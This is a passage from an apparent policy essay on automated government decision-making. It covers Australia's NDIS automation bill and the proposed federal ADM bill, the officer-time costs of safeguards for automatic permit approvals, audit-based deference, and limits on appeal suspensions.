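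Australia's Parliament has allowed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised the original bill in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). They accepted automation for simple decisions with clear criteria, but objected that the bill also covered discretionary judgements about a person's support needs. The bill replaced the usual internal review of automated decisions with a power for the agency's chief executive to intervene. They pointed out that officials use such powers in visa cases only in highly exceptional circumstances.

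Parliament passed the bill in August with amendments. *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, by the NDIS services company Plan Partners, lists human review of automated decisions as one of the amendments.

The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a broader bill in September. It would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk ones and give those affected a fast review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November, but the government was preparing its own framework and so was unlikely to support it.

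### Do safeguards bring the delay back?

Bagley's complaint about procedure applies to these safeguards too. Each may look reasonable, but together they could bring back the delays that governments bought AI to remove. An agency that fears lawsuits might also test and document far more than it needs to.

Some safeguards take much more officer time than others. Suppose a council automatically approves 3,000 clear-cut applications for loft conversions, each of which would have taken an officer 100 minutes to assess.

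| Safeguard | Officers' time per approval | Extra wait for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on 300 past files, at an hour each | 6 minutes | None |
| Rechecking 1 approval in 20, at an hour each | 3 minutes | None |
| Log, published rules and emailed notice | Almost none | None |
| Six-week wait before the permit takes effect | Almost none | Up to six weeks |

Testing and sampling together take 9 of the 100 minutes saved, and the applicant doesn't wait for either. A small council with 300 clear cases would spend an hour per case on the test alone, so councils should share a national test and each check only its own local policies.

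Caputo proposes deference to properly audited systems, which could limit this defensive paperwork. Challengers would have to identify a specific flaw, so an agency that met the audit standard would know it had done enough. The proposal depends on good auditors, and Caputo accepts that an agency's own staff may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team they are checking. He would add outside auditors and central review of the systems with the greatest impact.

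Waiting periods and suspensions are the safeguards most likely to bring back delay. If every appeal automatically suspends a permit, any opponent who can file an appeal can hold up the project. For a building permit, the suspension could lapse after ten working days unless a judge finds that the appeal raises a serious argument and extends it. Legislators could also limit automatic suspensions to irreversible work such as demolition. The courts would need enough staff to rule before the suspension lapses, since a ruling after demolition would come too late to save the building.

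An agency should suspend a benefit cut until it hears the appeal, because the claimant may have nothing else to live on. It can reduce the cost by hearing appeals sooner. If the decision to stop a benefit of £100 a week was correct, hearing the appeal after two weeks instead of eight reduces the overpayment from £800 to £200.
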